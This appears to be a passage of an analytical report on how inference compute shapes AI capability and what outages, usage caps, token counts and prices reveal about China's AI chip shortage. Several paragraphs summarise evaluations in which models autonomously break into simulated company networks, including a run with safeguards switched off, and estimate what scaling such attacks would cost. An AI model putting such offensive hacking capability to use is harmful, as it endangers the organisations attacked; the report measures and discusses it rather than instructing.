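The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured performance at token budgets well above the usual ones, counting all input, output and reasoning tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public tests. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised it and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it was told whether each one was right.

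The last column of the table shows each gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because McFadyen and colleagues compared very different budgets.

| Test | Token budgets compared | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
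| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because 10 million tokens is not much more than 7.3 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models had gained most of what they could from extra tokens before the usual limit, though they would have lost more under a much lower one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because it comes from 12 problems and varied between models by almost as much as the figure itself.

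McFadyen and colleagues scored generously, crediting a model with a task if any of its answers was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Their results therefore apply best to users who can check answers, as programmers often can. Splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but this gain also depends on someone being able to pick out the correct answer. On FrontierMath the gain was three points, and the newest models did slightly worse with the budget split, apparently because they made better use of one long run.

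Hacking tasks show the steadiest gains from larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. The model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

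Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. The estimate for a week may be too high for many tasks, because these round numbers grow faster than AISI's own fitted curve, on which tokens grow no faster than human time. But in a test by Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

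More reasoning can also make a task cheaper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar puzzle games at several levels of reasoning effort. At the low setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% and the test cost about $38,000. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and the test cost $26,000, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. With software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves, the score was at least 96.7% at every setting, and the cost never exceeded $23,500. On games that the model solved both with and without this software, the software cut the number of tokens by about half. A developer short of chips might therefore gain more from better software around the model than from a bigger budget.

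### What a tenfold shortage costs

Where each doubling of tokens adds the same number of points, the success rate S depends on the tokens per task, T, as follows:

S = a + b × log₁₀(T)

Here b is the percentage-point gain in success rate from using ten times as many tokens. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens each and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points from a 25-fold increase in tokens, so b is about 18.

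Suppose two developers have this model and 1,000 tasks to do. One has 50 billion tokens, or 50 million per task, and solves 300 tasks. The other has 5 billion.

If the second developer attempts all 1,000 tasks, it can use 5 million tokens on each. Its success rate falls by 18 points to 12%, so it solves about 120 tasks. If it keeps the success rate at 30% instead, it can attempt only 100 tasks and solves 30.

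Spreading the tokens thinly solves four times as many tasks as concentrating them, because the first few million tokens used on a task add the most to its chance of success. Each solved task takes about 41 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger one, so the tenfold shortage reduces the number of solved tasks by only 60%. But the unsolved tasks are the hard ones, including any that need more than 5 million tokens, and those may be worth the most. AISI found that with 50 million tokens, a frontier model had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take humans about 14 hours. With 2.5 million tokens, it reached that rate only on tasks that take about two hours. If the task length changes smoothly between those points, a cut from 50 million tokens to 5 million would shorten it to about three hours.

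A tenfold shortage of compute barely lowers scores on a test like HealthBench, because all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. A developer could limit its medical chatbot to that length and serve more people.

In AISI's illustrative model, a sixfold compute shortage, the middle of the earlier estimates for China, would lower scores by 14 points if it affected every task equally, but it could be spread unevenly. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million-token limit, which almost any company or ministry can afford for an important task. A national shortage limits how many tasks can have that budget, so someone has to decide which ones get it.

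### Inference inside training

Developers also use inference to train their models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. This repeats with new problems. The attempts are ordinary inference, because the model generates them one token at a time. Making synthetic data also uses inference, because an existing model generates the text used to train a new one.

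In a rough calculation, writing a token takes two operations per active weight and learning from it takes six, so writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. But by Somala's figures, chips use only a third to a fifth as much of their arithmetic capacity when writing as when training, so writing takes between half and five-eighths of the chip time. If the developer discards three of every four attempts, that share rises to at least four-fifths. These shares are hypothetical, and better software could lower them considerably.

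The deployment argument assumes the shortage comes after training, which makes less sense if much of training is inference. A developer short of inference capacity has to train its next model on fewer problems or with fewer attempts at each, which may make the model weaker. Heim told ChinaTalk that the line between training and deployment would become "increasingly fuzzy", citing AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing games against itself.

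Reinforcement learning suits China's mix of chips better than older training methods did, because copies of a model can attempt problems independently. A developer can run those attempts on H20s or Huawei chips at scattered sites and save its best Nvidia cluster for adjusting the weights. However, reinforcement learning also needs the same chips that serve customers.

The change also makes the deployment argument harder to tell apart from the older view, because a shortage of inference capacity during reinforcement learning could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models too.

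### Tokens per task in Chinese and American models

If Chinese models need more tokens than American ones for the same task, China's compute shortage is worse than its chip count suggests. There is little evidence on this because most comparisons are of prices. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Every run used the same number of tokens, so the figures do not show how many each model needs. V4-Pro could use about 70 times as many tokens as Opus for the same money, but processing them would still require enough chips.

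AISI's scores on The Last Ones are more informative. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished. The Decoder estimates that open-weight models lag by about seven months on this test. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens on four of six tests, counting only tasks the models could solve. A Chinese model several months behind therefore probably needs more tokens on hard tasks, if it can do them at all. On easy tasks, the difference may be small or even favour the Chinese model.

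Cost per task depends on both the price of tokens and the number used. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that DeepSeek's V4 Flash did very well on this measure in a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The model cost only $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, so its cost per task could have been low even if it used a great many tokens.

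Models should be compared by tokens per solved task multiplied by compute per token. Even a fair count of tokens is not enough, because compute per token differs between models. For example, V4.1-Flash could generate more than six times as many tokens as Kimi K3 with the same amount of computation. The leading American companies keep their compute per token secret.

### Uses that need little inference

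Some of the most worrying uses of AI take very little compute. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute.

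AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not prove that the model could break into a well-defended real company. But the fastest run cost only $50, and an intelligence agency could easily afford to spend 1,000 times that, or $50,000, on a harder target.

A shortage of chips would not limit such runs much either. A run of The Last Ones has a budget of 100 million tokens, less than a third of what one chip in DeepSeek's early-2025 fleet could process in a day. Ten thousand such runs would take one trillion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 440 trillion a day estimated earlier for China's chips. If a frontier model needed ten times as much compute per token as DeepSeek's did, the share would still be about 2%.

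China would need a good enough model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Open-weight models had been catching up on shorter hacking tasks, where they trailed by six to ten months in 2025, but AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest jumps in ability. For this kind of use, delaying China's best models by a year would matter far more than halving the number of agents it can run. In the older view, the controls aim to cause such a delay, and that aim fits several of the uses BIS named in 2022, such as designing weapons. But a shortage of chips could limit the tracking of a whole population through cameras, because that needs inference all day.

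## Reading outages, usage caps and price rises

Estimates of supply and demand for tokens are rough, so it helps to look at how Chinese developers have treated their customers. Since 2024 they have turned people away, slowed their services, raised prices and let requests fail. But most of these episodes could have causes other than a shortage of inference capacity, and the developers seldom announced how long the trouble lasted.

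### The first episodes, 2024 and 2025

Moonshot's chatbot Kimi went down for at least two days in March 2024 after a sudden rise in traffic, according to Jiang's *Outage hits Chinese chatbot of tech unicorn Moonshot AI*. Two months later, Moonshot began selling faster responses. The Star's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi Chatbot, China’s answer to ChatGPT, offers premium service* (2024) lists prices from 5.2 yuan for four days of priority use to 399 yuan for a year.

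By June the problem seemed to have spread. Lim (2024), in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, relayed a report by The Information, an American technology news site. According to that report, Kuaishou, a video platform, had limited how many people could try its video generator, Kling. Moonshot was warning users that it might run short of compute at peak hours, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had told corporate customers with heavy needs to wait in line. None of the companies confirmed this, and ByteDance declined to comment on "market rumors".

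In November 2023, Alibaba dropped a plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed US export controls on chips, which it said "may materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers. The statement was a forecast, and it also gave shareholders a reason for the cancellation that was outside the company's control.

DeepSeek's first shortage is better documented. In early February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling API credit because it lacked capacity. The Japan Times (2025) reported that sales resumed after nearly three weeks, but that a DeepSeek representative warned server capacity would remain limited during the day.

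According to DeepSeek's published server figures from the same week, it used only about 2,200 chips at its peak. That is a small fleet for such a popular product, and DeepSeek could probably have enlarged it by spending more money or taking chips from research. Customers did face a shortage, but that is weak evidence of how many chips China had.

### January to May 2026

The longest run of rationing came when coding agents became popular. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that a severe shortage of compute was making the major developers and cloud companies limit access and raise prices. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, blamed agents such as OpenClaw, which he said need tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task.

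Most of the table comes from an AI-generated digest that Caixin published with its article, so some details may be wrong. Asia Society describes the cap on sign-ups. Lv and Zhang report the February price rise in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Measure or event | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Zhipu | Capped new sign-ups for its coding plan at 20% of the earlier daily number | Demand overwhelmed its servers |
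| 12 February | Zhipu | Raised coding plan prices by more than 30% | Surging demand |
| Spring Festival (February) | ByteDance | Switched off a phone feature of its chatbot, Doubao, for the holiday | To save chips and prevent failures |
| Spring Festival (February) | Alibaba | Suspended non-essential work in its Qwen unit | To free compute for AI models |
| Late March | DeepSeek | Had an outage of nearly 12 hours | General shortage of compute |
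| April | Alibaba Cloud | Stopped selling its basic coding package, while the premium one often sold out | Shortage of compute |
| 13 April | Zhipu | Refunded coding plan customers | General shortage of compute |

The digest also lists overloaded or suspended APIs at MiniMax and Moonshot, and periodic quotas at the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

Zhipu went further in public than other companies by asking Chinese and foreign AI chip suppliers for help on 21 February, after launching its GLM-5 model. In the same appeal, it admitted to unclear usage rules, a slow rollout and a badly designed upgrade for existing subscribers, so some customer complaints had nothing to do with chips. Its shares fell nearly 23% on the next trading day.

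Moonshot's API limits on tokens per minute quickly became tight after it launched Kimi K2.5 early in 2026. According to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), some business customers offered spending commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority. If this is accurate, it is strong evidence of a shortage at the going price, since customers would have little reason to offer money for priority if there were enough capacity. But the story also makes Moonshot look good to the investors it depends on.

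When DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, it warned that it had very limited capacity to serve the larger version, V4-Pro, because it was short of high-end compute, according to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here*. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek expected throughput problems until the second half of the year, when Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were due. In its English release note, DeepSeek omits the warning and says only that the API is available.

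### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). On 19 July it stopped selling new subscriptions. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company's post on X: "Our GPUs are feeling it." Moonshot said that 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to the limits of its capacity.

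In a longer Chinese statement, Moonshot said that requests had far exceeded its projections and that it would devote all available compute to existing subscribers, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). In the passages the press quoted, Moonshot did not mention export controls or explain why it had no more chips.

The halt applied to new consumer subscriptions, which is narrower than some headlines suggested. Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* points out that Moonshot did not announce a halt to other ways of using K3. The company was also reorganising its subscriptions at the time. Moonshot AI's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026), dated 20 July, apologises for confusing customers and says that the company was still revising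 the new plans. Existing customers could renew, and Moonshot was preparing to let them upgrade, for example from a 199-yuan plan to a 699-yuan one, so it still planned to sell more capacity to people who already paid.

According to the same notice, the new plans were not yet on sale "due to computing capacity constraints" and their launch date was undecided. Moonshot had promised to reopen subscriptions in batches, and *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds that this would continue until normal service returned. Neither the statements nor the notice gave a date for reopening. The length of the halt matters because three days would look like a spike in demand at launch, while three months would be hard to explain without a lasting shortage.

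In *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge in demand. But he says the main reason for the halt was more likely that the company failed to foresee how popular K3 would be. He also calls the model very demanding to run.

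His last point may matter most. K3 uses more than three times as many active weights per token as Kimi K2 did. Suppose Moonshot had just enough chips to serve its K2 customers. If they had all switched to K3 and used as many tokens as before, Moonshot could have served fewer than a third of them, even with no new users. Moonshot chose to offer a model of that size, presumably because it thought a stronger model was worth the extra compute.

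Tencent had a similar problem two weeks earlier. Demand for its Hy3 model, released on 6 July, temporarily overloaded its systems, but Caixin's *Tencent Expands AI Computing Capacity After Hy3 Demand Surge* (2026) reported by 11 July that the company had rapidly added capacity. Tencent could hardly have expanded within five days if chips had been equally scarce everywhere in China. A large cloud company can take chips from other work, while a start-up that rents its compute has to find someone willing to rent it more, and may be short of money as well as chips.

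Moonshot also had a reason to advertise its popularity. It was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026), and investors like to hear that demand exceeds what a company can handle. Still, Moonshot gave up sales in the week when interest in K3 was probably highest, which makes advertising a less likely motive.

### Autumn 2026

Moonshot improved its model despite the shortage in July. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

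By late November, the reported trouble at Moonshot and Zhipu was with building their next models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who said the usual six months between its major releases could grow to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, adds that Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers, and that Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027.

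Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but the launch was delayed. One source said this was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. The new US rule on rented chips could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, based on an older model with 750 billion weights.

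These delays fit the older view of the controls better than the deployment argument. But they are partly forecasts, and Moonshot's delay depends on a complete loss of foreign compute, which the November rule does not impose.

### What executives and researchers said

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November 2025 that the company put its own needs first when chips were scarce and had enough for internal use. Without the constraint, he said, "our cloud revenue would be growing more quickly" (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*). By this account, the shortage affected Tencent's cloud customers but not its own products or its Hunyuan models.

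Tencent's supply seems to have improved after that. Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company expected capital spending to rise sharply, especially in the second half of the year, as more Chinese-designed chips became available. On its next results call, Tencent said it had "substantially stepped up" its "procurement of compute". By late November, though, Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays to their expansion. ByteDance is privately held, so it does not have to answer shareholders' questions in public.

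DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that a shortage of compute is what keeps China's best laboratories from catching up with their American rivals, according to a transcript that leaked on 23 July (Trivium China, *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck*, 2026). He had less reason to think about publicity in a private meeting, but he may have wanted the investors' money for chips. His remark was also about catching up, which has more to do with building models than with serving them.

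Researchers told visitors much the same. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American institute Ai2, describes visiting Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, Meituan, Xiaomi and others in spring 2026. He found the labs desperate for more Nvidia chips, which they considered the best for training, and wrote that "everyone is limited in progress by not having more of it". They spoke well of Huawei's chips and other alternatives for inference, and many had access to Huawei's.

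Lambert published his notes within weeks of Caixin's report on rationing, yet the shortage he heard about was in training. This may be only weak evidence against the deployment argument, because he mostly met researchers, who he says often dismissed the business side as somebody else's problem. Researchers notice when they lack training chips, but the staff who handle customers' complaints might have given him a different answer.

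In Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, another writer who toured the laboratories, including Moonshot, concludes that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. The article mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The two writers may have travelled in the same group, in which case their accounts are not independent.

### Which signs count for most

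A sign is strong evidence of a chip shortage if companies with a shortage show it much more often than other companies do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 50% chance of being short of chips. If 60% of companies with a shortage and 40% of the others have an outage in a given quarter, an outage raises that probability only to 60%. If 20% of companies with a shortage and 2% of the others close their subscriptions, a closure raises it to 91%.

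Nobody has measured these rates, so the ranking below is a judgement. It covers only whether a company lacked chips. Why it lacked them is a separate question, especially since American developers have also rationed their services.

| Sign, strongest first | What else could produce it | What would point to a lack of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chip shortage | An excuse for bad planning, or advertising | The speaker gives details that others can check |
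| Closed subscription | A launch spike, or a flat fee set too low | Sales stay closed for weeks |
| Slow output | A large model, or a wish to cut costs | Other hosts run the same model faster at the same price |
| Price rise | A wish for profit, or a better product | The company limits sales as well |
| Outage | A failed software update, an attack or a launch spike | Failures cluster at busy hours |

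Some company statements about shortages are much better evidence than others. Lau's is among the best because he told shareholders that the shortage was costing Tencent money, although it was also a convenient explanation for slow growth. DeepSeek was unusually specific in its warning about V4-Pro, saying which chips it was waiting for and when they would arrive.

It is therefore odd that DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on V4-Pro permanent in May, before the second half of the year. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* notes that the company did not say whether a larger supply of Huawei chips was the reason. At launch, V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash, which DeepSeek attributed to the shortage. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and V4-Flash uses 13 billion, so V4-Pro needs a little under four times as much arithmetic. The rest of the price gap looks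 like a premium meant to limit demand. The cut removed that premium by bringing V4-Pro's price down to about three times V4-Flash's launch price. Either DeepSeek found more capacity early, or it decided that winning customers mattered more than protecting the service.

A company that closes a subscription normally loses revenue, so the closure is more convincing evidence of a compute shortage than a press statement. The main doubt is that a company with plenty of chips might also stop selling a flat-fee plan, because a subscriber who runs agents all day may use more compute than the monthly fee pays for. This could explain why Alibaba Cloud dropped its basic coding package and kept the premium one. It may also partly explain what happened at Moonshot, which was redesigning its plans and announced no halt to its API, where customers pay for each token.

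Usage caps alone show very little, because nearly every flat-fee plan has them. Moonshot AI's coding plan allows roughly 300 to 1,200 requests every five hours, according to a reply in *429 error "We're receiving too many requests at the moment*, a thread on the company's forum. That is one request every 15 to 60 seconds, enough for many users who run a single agent. A cap becomes informative when a company tightens it for customers who have already paid.

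Slow output is easy to misread. Shen reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models, but a model that large would be fairly slow on anyone's chips. It is better to compare companies that run the same model. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* does this for the August version of V4-Pro:

| Provider | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
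| DigitalOcean | 12.1 | $2.20 |
| Nebius | 20.9 | $1.85 |
| DeepSeek | 21.8 | $1.77 |
| Novita | 22.7 | $1.86 |

DeepSeek took 80% longer than DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, but this could easily be a commercial choice rather than a sign of overloaded servers. Nebius, a Dutch company that can buy Nvidia chips freely, was almost as slow. Processing more requests together makes each answer slower and cheaper, and DeepSeek was the cheapest of the four.

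Zhipu's price rise in February could easily have had causes other than a chip shortage. The company had listed its shares a month earlier, its adjusted annual loss had grown from 97 million yuan to 2.5 billion over three years, and it had just improved its product. Prices that vary with the time of day are better evidence about capacity. From 16 August, DeepSeek charged half as much for its API outside peak hours. That fits the daytime shortage it had described in 2025, but it also means that DeepSeek had chips to spare at other times. Electricity companies also charge less outside peak hours without any embargo, so this pricing alone doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage.

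Outages are the weakest sign of a chip shortage, although Asia Society calls DeepSeek's frequent service problems "the telltale signs" of overloaded servers. A shortage should cause slow answers and refused requests at busy hours, with fewer at night. DeepSeek's outage in March lasted nearly 12 hours, which sounds more like a technical fault. A record of when its smaller problems occurred would be better evidence, especially if compared with the same record for a company with plenty of chips.

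Several signs of a chip shortage at one company are stronger evidence than any one of them alone, provided that they do not all stem from a single launch. Zhipu's record is the most persuasive. Between January and April 2026 it capped sign-ups, raised prices, publicly asked for chips and refunded customers. Seeking profit could explain the higher prices, but it would not readily explain turning away four-fifths of new customers. Bad planning could explain the January cap, but Zhipu then had three months to rent more chips and was still issuing refunds in April.

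## Reading token volumes and low prices

While Zhipu and Moonshot were turning customers away, Chinese officials reported enormous growth in AI use, and Chinese models sold for a fraction of American prices. The growth and low prices are evidence against a chip shortage, but they are not conclusive, because the compute needed per token varies widely and a company can have many reasons to charge little.

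### The official counts

China's National Data Administration, the government's data regulator, publishes average daily token counts. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) gives the figure for the end of June 2025, and Zhu, in *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*, gives the next two figures. State media put the June 2026 figure at over 500 trillion. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes that figure as a measure of total processing by models. ByteDance, Google and OpenAI have announced their own counts. The table converts Google's monthly totals and OpenAI's per-minute rate into daily figures.

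| Count | Date | Tokens per day | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | National total |
| China | End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National total |
| China | March 2026 | over 140 trillion | National total |
| China | June 2026 | about 500 trillion | National total |
| ByteDance | June 2026 | over 180 trillion | All use of its Doubao models |
| Google | July 2025 | about 33 trillion | All its products and its API |
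| Google | October 2025 | about 43 trillion | All its products and its API |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | about 8.6 trillion | API only, without ChatGPT |

The American figures are too old to compare with China's 2026 figures. But in mid-2025, Google alone processed about as many tokens as the official total for all of China.

The jump to 500 trillion looks suspicious next to ByteDance's figures. *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026) reports that Doubao's count rose from 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 to 120 trillion at the start of April 2026 and over 180 trillion in June. If the national and company counts cover the same things, everyone in China except ByteDance went from about 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion in three months, a sixteenfold rise that is hard to believe. Perhaps officials widened their definition, or ByteDance counts calls that the regulator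 leaves out.

A second source for the 500 trillion is a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. According to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese finance site, CAICT called this nearly four times the December 2025 level. That implies at least 125 trillion in December, compared with the regulator's figure of 100 trillion.

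Counts for 2025 differ even more. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) gives the official total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens, or about 58 trillion a day. Securities Times (证券时报), in *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), puts language model use on China's public clouds that year at 1,944 trillion tokens, or about 5 trillion a day. The public-cloud count is about one-eleventh of the official one, presumably because it leaves out what companies process for their own apps.

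ByteDance had 49.5% of the public-cloud total, or 2.6 trillion tokens a day. It also said that Doubao's use had grown more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, so Doubao's count in June 2025 was below 18 trillion. Most of ByteDance's tokens therefore probably came from its own products. A national count can grow quickly when a few companies add AI features to apps that hundreds of millions of people already use.

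### Why tokens are a poor unit of work

A token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. Doubao Work, ByteDance's product for office tasks, also offers models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. 吕 (2026) notes in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* that the product shows customers a different multiplier for each model, which sets how fast the model uses up their quota. National statistics have no such multiplier. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said in November 2026 that the agency would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, according to the business news site Yicai (2026).

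Within one model, an output token takes more chip time than an input token, and a cached input token takes hardly any. ByteDance's prices for Doubao 2.1 Pro, its best model in June 2026, reflect this. A million output tokens cost 30 yuan, a million input tokens 6 yuan, and a million cached input tokens 1.2 yuan.

Cached input can still make up most of a bill. The agent described earlier reads 10.1 million tokens over 100 steps, of which only 200,000 are new. If it also writes 50,000 tokens, the task costs about 14.6 yuan at Doubao's prices, and four-fifths of that is for cached input. The average price is 1.4 yuan per million tokens, less than a twentieth of the output price. A task like this adds about 10 million tokens to the national count, but only about 250,000 of them are new work for the chips.

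Video generation, which ByteDance credits with part of Doubao's growth, also makes it harder to estimate compute from token counts. A video generator usually processes all the tokens of a clip together and refines them over many passes, so the compute per video token has no fixed relation to the compute per text token.

### From tokens to chips

DeepSeek's servers averaged 428 million tokens per chip per day in February 2025. At that rate, processing 100 trillion tokens a day would take about 234,000 H800s.

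To see how the answer depends on the traffic, one can split DeepSeek's day into its parts. About 95 servers read 266 billion uncached input tokens, and 131 wrote 168 billion output tokens. With eight chips per server, that is 350 million uncached input tokens or 160 million output tokens per chip per day. If cached input takes no chip time, then for DeepSeek's V3:

chips needed = uncached input per day / 350 million + output per day / 160 million

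The table applies this formula to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the other models, it scales the result by the number of active weights. In the agent traffic, 95% of the tokens are input and 90% of the input comes from caches, the share Moonshot reports for coding.

| Traffic | V4-Flash (13 billion active) | V3 (37 billion) | V4-Pro (49 billion) | Kimi K3 (104 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's, without caching | 126,000 | 359,000 | 476,000 | 1,010,000 |
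| DeepSeek's, as reported | 82,000 | 234,000 | 310,000 | 658,000 |
| Agents, mostly cached | 21,000 | 58,000 | 77,000 | 164,000 |

Serving the same 100 trillion tokens could take anywhere from 21,000 to a million chips. Scaling by active weights is crude, since it leaves out memory and later software improvements. The figures for agents are probably too low because a model writes every token more slowly when the text is long.

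For the official 500 trillion tokens a day, the figures are five times as large. If all that traffic resembled DeepSeek's and ran on V3, China would need 1.17 million H800s just for serving. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report from the Chinese state news agency, gives the country's AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. If 70% of them served customers, each would have to process about 320 million tokens a day, close to the 350 million that DeepSeek's fleet could average. On those assumptions, China's serving chips were nearly full, but they had plenty of spare capacity if the tokens came mostly from small models or agents' caches.

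Growth rates are a little more informative. Xinhua reports that AI computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, rising by 177%. The official token count rose about seventeenfold over the same year, so each unit of capacity processed roughly six times as many tokens. Some of this may come from idle chips going into use, but much of it probably comes from tokens that take less computation, given how much agents reread and how much DeepSeek improved its models. New chips account for only a small part of the increase, so a fast-growing token count is weak evidence that China has plenty of chips.

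The same Xinhua report gives a utilisation rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities. The figure covers all computing facilities and is an average, so it doesn't show that more than a quarter of China's AI chips are idle. DeepSeek's server use averaged 82% of its daily peak, so a fleet can be full at peak hours and still look partly idle over the day.

### Prices in 2026

Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, compared prices for a million output tokens in July. Doubao's price is from June and is converted from yuan.

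| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Anthropic | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | $4.40 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | ByteDance | a little over $4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 |

Fable cost 57 times as much as V4-Pro but only about three times as much as K3. Costs among the Chinese models varied more than seventeenfold, which is too much for any single explanation of "cheap Chinese AI" to cover.

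CAICT's October report, based on data from January to August, gives the broadest update on prices. It found that prices had clearly risen in China and abroad after two years of price war. The average Chinese price rose from 6.8 yuan per million tokens in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, compared with about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign models released in 2026. These prices are normalised, presumably as a blend of input and output prices, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

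The Chinese average nearly doubled, but individual prices moved in both directions. Zhipu raised its prices in February and March, as Caixin reported, but DeepSeek and Tencent Cloud began cutting theirs in May. The average may have risen partly because developers released larger models such as K3, which cost more to run.

### What it costs to serve a model

The best evidence on costs is still DeepSeek's account of its own servers. It assumed that an H800 cost $2 an hour to rent, so the 1,814 chips it used on an average day cost about $87,000. If DeepSeek had charged R1's list price for every token it processed that day, it would have earned $562,000:

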